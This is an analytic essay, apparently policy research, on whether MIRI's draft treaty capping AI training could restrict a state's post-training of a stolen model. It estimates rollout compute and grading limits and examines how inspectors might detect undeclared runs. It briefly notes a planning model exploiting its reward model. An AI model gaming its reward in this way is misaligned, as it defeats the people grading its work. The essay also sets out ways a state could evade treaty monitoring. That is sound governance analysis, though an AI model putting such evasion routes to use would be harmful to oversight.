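Some scientific claims take far longer to check than any experiment lasts. In a May 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel disputes the idea that science's verifiability will make AI unusually good at scientific breakthroughs. The ancient Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody measured such a shift until 1838. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, so a grader that scored theories by accuracy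 would have trained an AI model to reject it.

Patel's other examples show that evidence against a theory can be just as misleading. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him. Almost a century later, scientists realised that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights. Patel concludes that it is hard to build a reinforcement learning loop for big conceptual breakthroughs, because people recognise them only decades or centuries later.

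This is persuasive for new theories, but most laboratory work has more modest aims. Ginkgo wanted to lower the price per gram, and a recipe could do that whether or not anyone understood why it worked. GPT-5 suggested reasons why its best recipes worked, and Smith and colleagues found those reasons plausible but in need of further experiments. Training on the price would have rewarded a good recipe equally whether GPT-5's explanation was right or wrong.

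Optimizing a recipe for one protein also doesn't reliably make it work for others. When the team used one of its best recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see on a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists testing on a single protein and a single system among the project's limitations. A state could train models on targets like this one at a time, wherever it had an instrument to measure success, but someone would first have to decide which measurements were worth improving.

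## A draft treaty's cap on further training

A treaty's compute cap would restrict a state's training more if the cap were lower or if each rollout took more computation.

No treaty caps AI training, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, have drafted one in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and limit the size of training runs.

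| Computation in one run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Inspectors must approve | Inspectors must approve |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

The right-hand column would apply to a state training a stolen model. Its limit is lower because the weights of many strong models are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but think governments can prevent large changes to them. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights.

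Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to hand over all the training code, give inspectors supervised access to all the data, and estimate the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

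The draft's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning and self-play. Prompting doesn't count, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Research on reinforcement learning falls under a general rule rather than one of its own. The coalition would monitor or ban research into training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or scientific discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

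A state that used an approved method to improve predictions about cells would therefore probably comply with the research rules. Military planning is harder to classify. It is a specific application, but a model that got much better at planning might also become more capable in general, and the coalition's research division would have to decide whether the rules allowed such training. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it could achieve that aim even if a state trained a model to be better at military planning.

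### Revisions and rival plans

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same three thresholds as the draft. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), published in July, compares eight proposals, four of which limit training, including the draft treaty. The other three would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and none of them sets a FLOP limit on post-training. One of the three, by Miotti and colleagues, would instead require a licence for changes of any size that make a model more capable.

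*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's chip time that goes into making its models more capable. In its example, published in November, that share falls from 66% to 20%. This would limit experiments as well as final training runs, but it relies on companies logging what every chip is doing. A government secretly working on a stolen model would be unlikely to keep such logs.

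The political prospects for any binding cap are poor. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, reports that twenty countries and the European Union have called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, and at the UN Security Council the American president's science adviser rejected centralised international control.

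### What a rollout costs

By a common rule of thumb, training on one rollout takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. A token is a word or part of a word. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token, often a small fraction of the total. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Updating the weights takes about 6 more, 2 to run the text through the model again and 4 to work backwards to find how each weight should change.

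For a model with 30 billion active parameters and rollouts of 20,000 tokens, one rollout takes 8 × 30 billion × 20,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The cap of 10²³ FLOP would allow about 21 million rollouts, four times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Even the 10²² FLOP that the draft leaves unmonitored would allow 2.1 million, more than NVIDIA reports for Nemotron 3 Super.

These totals are sensitive to the assumptions.

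| Assumptions | FLOP per rollout | Rollouts up to 10²² | Rollouts up to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 million | 21 million |
| A reward model of the same size reads each attempt | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 208,000 | 2.1 million |
| Agent tasks of a million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 42,000 | 417,000 |
| 300 billion active parameters and a million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4,200 | 42,000 |

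A rubric judge could use more compute than the reward model in the table. If a judge of the same size reread the whole attempt for each of seven criteria, it would add 14 FLOP per parameter per token to the original 8. The formula also omits the compute for relating each token to all the earlier ones, which is minor in short texts but can account for most of the compute in very long ones. The last two rows are therefore probably too generous.

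The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, but Articles II and IV don't specify whether that includes generating the rollouts. If only the updates count, the counted compute falls from 8 to 6, and the cap allows 28 million rollouts instead of 21 million. The difference is larger when a trainer discards most rollouts. If it generates ten for each one it learns from, the compute used per rollout kept is 10 × 2 + 6 = 26, of which the treaty would count 6. The articles also don't specify whether the compute for successive runs on one model is added together.

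Inspectors would also have to choose between counting operations and counting chip time. If R1-Zero's processors matched NVIDIA's H100, which the draft uses as its unit, they could have performed 3.6 × 10²³ operations at full speed in the run's 101,000 processor-hours. The formula gives only 2.5 × 10²² for 5.3 million rollouts. Differences in model size and rollout length may explain some of this fourteenfold gap, but chips also spend much of their time waiting for data when they generate text. An inspector would have put R1-Zero well over the cap by assuming full speed, but at a quarter of the cap by using the formula.

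### Whether computation or scores run out first

The cap allows 21 million rollouts, but a state would often run out of scores long before reaching it. The next table uses rates from the earlier cases to show how much of the cap a state could use in a year with each grader, at 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per rollout.

| Grader | Scores in a year | Share of the 10²³ cap |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic laboratory, 200 scores a day | 73,000 | 0.4% |
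| Forecasts by 1,000 analysts, eight attempts at each question | 120,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 officers, 20 minutes per plan | 600,000 | 3% |
| Combat simulator on 100 computers, 36 seconds per battle | 88 million | 420% |

Lowering the cap tenfold would make no difference to the first three. To restrict the laboratory, the cap would have to fall below 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a small fraction of what the draft leaves unmonitored. A limit that low would affect many ordinary users. A cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI compares to one at a well-funded university laboratory, could reach it in about six hours at the speed the draft assumes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a researcher named Puri, who warns that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks using small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

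The simulator, by contrast, could score enough battles to use up the whole cap in under three months, so a lower cap would reduce the training. A lower cap would also reduce training in mathematics and code, where answer keys and tests supply scores almost without limit. The cap therefore restricts training more where grading is automatic than where it depends on experts or experiments.

This pattern depends on small models and short rollouts. For a model with 300 billion active parameters and a million tokens per rollout, the cap allows only 42,000 rollouts. If each took 20 minutes to grade, 100 officers could grade them all in 17 working days, so computation would clearly run out first. But a rollout that long might be a full campaign plan. If each took an officer a whole day to grade, the panel would grade about 25,000 a year, using 60% of the cap. For large models on long tasks, the limits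 on computation and grading could therefore be close together.

A trainer could also use each grade more than once. Making ten updates from every graded attempt would raise the compute from 8 FLOP per parameter per token to 62, and training on the officers' 600,000 grades would use 22% of the cap instead of 3%. But training repeatedly on old attempts can make a model less accurate, so the state couldn't count on ten updates being ten times as useful as one.

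A more serious objection to the claim that scores run out first is that a state could train a reward model on the officers' grades and use it to score as many attempts as the cap allows. The quality of the scores would then be the limit, rather than their number. If the planning model learned to exploit the reward model, as happened with medical rubrics, much of the permitted computation would be useless or harmful unless officers kept checking. The share of the cap that a state could use productively would depend on how good its reward model was, and nobody has published that measurement for military planning.

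### What the state already has

The strongest objection to relying on a cap is that a stolen model already has most of its abilities. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. A state that stole the weights of any one of them would have a model trained with at least a hundred times as much computation as the draft would let it add.

Whether further training could add new abilities is still in dispute, but in two of the earlier cases a stronger starting model helped more than extra training. GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed weaker language models trained to choose genes, and GPT-5.6 Terra outperformed weaker ones trained to judge evidence for forecasts.

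Scher and colleagues concede that if a model can already cause catastrophic harm when people simply use it, governments will have to control its use as well as further training. Their draft concentrates on training because they want the halt to begin before such a model exists. Continued research would also weaken the cap, so they want to restrict research as well. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that rate held for further training, 10²³ FLOP would achieve as much after two years as 9 × 10²³ does today.

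Even the best models aren't yet good at everything a state might want. They score only modestly on *MA-Bench*, the test of military mission analysis, which suggests that further training could still make them much better at such analysis if the state could grade their work.

Prompting and software tools can also improve results without training, as in GPT-5's protein experiments. A planning staff could have a stolen model write 300 plans and use a program to reject those with impossible fuel or timing. Scher and colleagues expect that someone may discover a prompting method that makes an old model much better at an important task, and their technical body would test models to track such changes. But it would test models from declared training, so it might never test a stolen one. These methods work less well for planning than for mathematics, because a program that checks fuel can't choose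 the best of the plans that pass.

Training a model to copy another model's answers needs no verifier either. The trainer only has to update the weights, which takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training the 30-billion-parameter model on a million answers of 20,000 tokens each would take 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a third of the amount that triggers monitoring. The state would still need a better model to copy from, and imitation could damage the stolen model's other skills.

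*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a different policy conclusion from theft and copying. It argues that slowing American developers would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy from and steal. A slowdown would reduce the benefit of theft itself, whereas a cap on further training applies only after the theft. But a slowdown wouldn't help with models that thieves had already taken.

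### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have good evidence about an honestly declared run above 10²² FLOP. The training code would include the grader, or at least the software that calls it, and inspectors could tell from the data whether the tasks were mathematics problems or campaign plans. A defence ministry would be reluctant to show either the code or the data to a rival's inspectors. The draft allows inspectors to review sensitive data on site, under supervision and without copying it, but they would still learn what the state was training its model to do.

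The state would not have to report training runs below 10²² FLOP to inspectors. The laboratory, the analysts and the officers in the earlier table all fall below that threshold in their first year. Inspectors would therefore get the least information about the runs with the most expensive human or experimental grading.

Undeclared training is a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most undeclared sites of about 10,000 H100s, chiefly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, if the owners did not try to conceal them. Detection gets much harder below that size. But at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about three hours. Methods that find very large sites can help prevent the training of a new frontier model, but they are poorly suited to enforcing a limit on post-training.

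Scher and colleagues would also exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s, partly because these would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same calculation, they would reach 10²³ FLOP, the cap on further training, in 73 days. In practice, the exemption may allow less training than this suggests, because at the efficiency implied by the estimate for R1-Zero, reinforcement learning on 16 H100s would take nearly three years to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption might have to fall to eight chips.

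If computation is hard to detect, inspectors might look for the grading instead. Large grading efforts need people, equipment and records, but each kind of grading also has ordinary uses.

| Grading effort | What inspectors might find | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Combat simulators | Thousands of short battles from the same starting point | Officer training, studies of new weapons |
| Expert panels | Many officers marking plans for the same few problems | Staff-college examinations, tests of planning software |
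| Automated laboratories | Repeated rounds of experiments that a model designed | Drug research, cheaper manufacturing |
| Forecast archives | Dated probabilities matched with outcomes | Checking analysts' accuracy |

The Air Force experiments show that a panel is weak evidence of reinforcement learning. They had officers, software-written plans and a verdict on each plan, yet the published accounts mention no reinforcement learning. A training run could also have used the same robots and result files as the Ginkgo project. It would have differed in what the computers did with the scores afterwards, so someone inspecting only the laboratory couldn't have told the two apart.

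Suppose a country has 1,000 large simulators, panels and laboratories, and five of them supply scores for prohibited training. A warning sign appears at four of those five and at 10% of the others. Inspectors would have about 104 suspicious sites, only four of which supply scores for prohibited training. The draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, so visiting every suspicious site would take more than five years. The United States and China would also both have to agree to each inspection.

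Independent signs would narrow the search quickly. If a second sign were as common as the first, about 13 sites would show both, and roughly a quarter of those would be involved. If inspectors also required a third, about 70% of the sites showing all three would be involved, but the inspectors would have missed about half of all involved sites. In practice, signs are rarely independent, because a busy laboratory buys more materials, employs more people and uses more computers whatever it is working on.

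*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for detecting banned research. Several could also help inspectors find out whether experts' grades are being used to train a model. They include reviews of training data, interviews, financial records of hiring and chip rental, and rewards for whistleblowers. Inspectors could also test a declared model for gains that its declared training doesn't explain. A panel of 100 officers offers more potential witnesses than a small team of programmers, but an officer who grades plans may not know whether the grades will train a model or help to choose between suppliers.

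Finding a grader wouldn't prove a violation, because the draft doesn't ban simulators, panels or laboratories. A country could build them openly for years while training within the cap, then withdraw from the treaty after twelve months' notice and use everything it had built in much larger runs. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could stockpile chips for a similar sudden breakout, and would let the coalition limit annual chip production to prevent this. They propose no such limit on archives of graded plans or experimental results, and it would be hard to write one that didn't also restrict military education and medical research.
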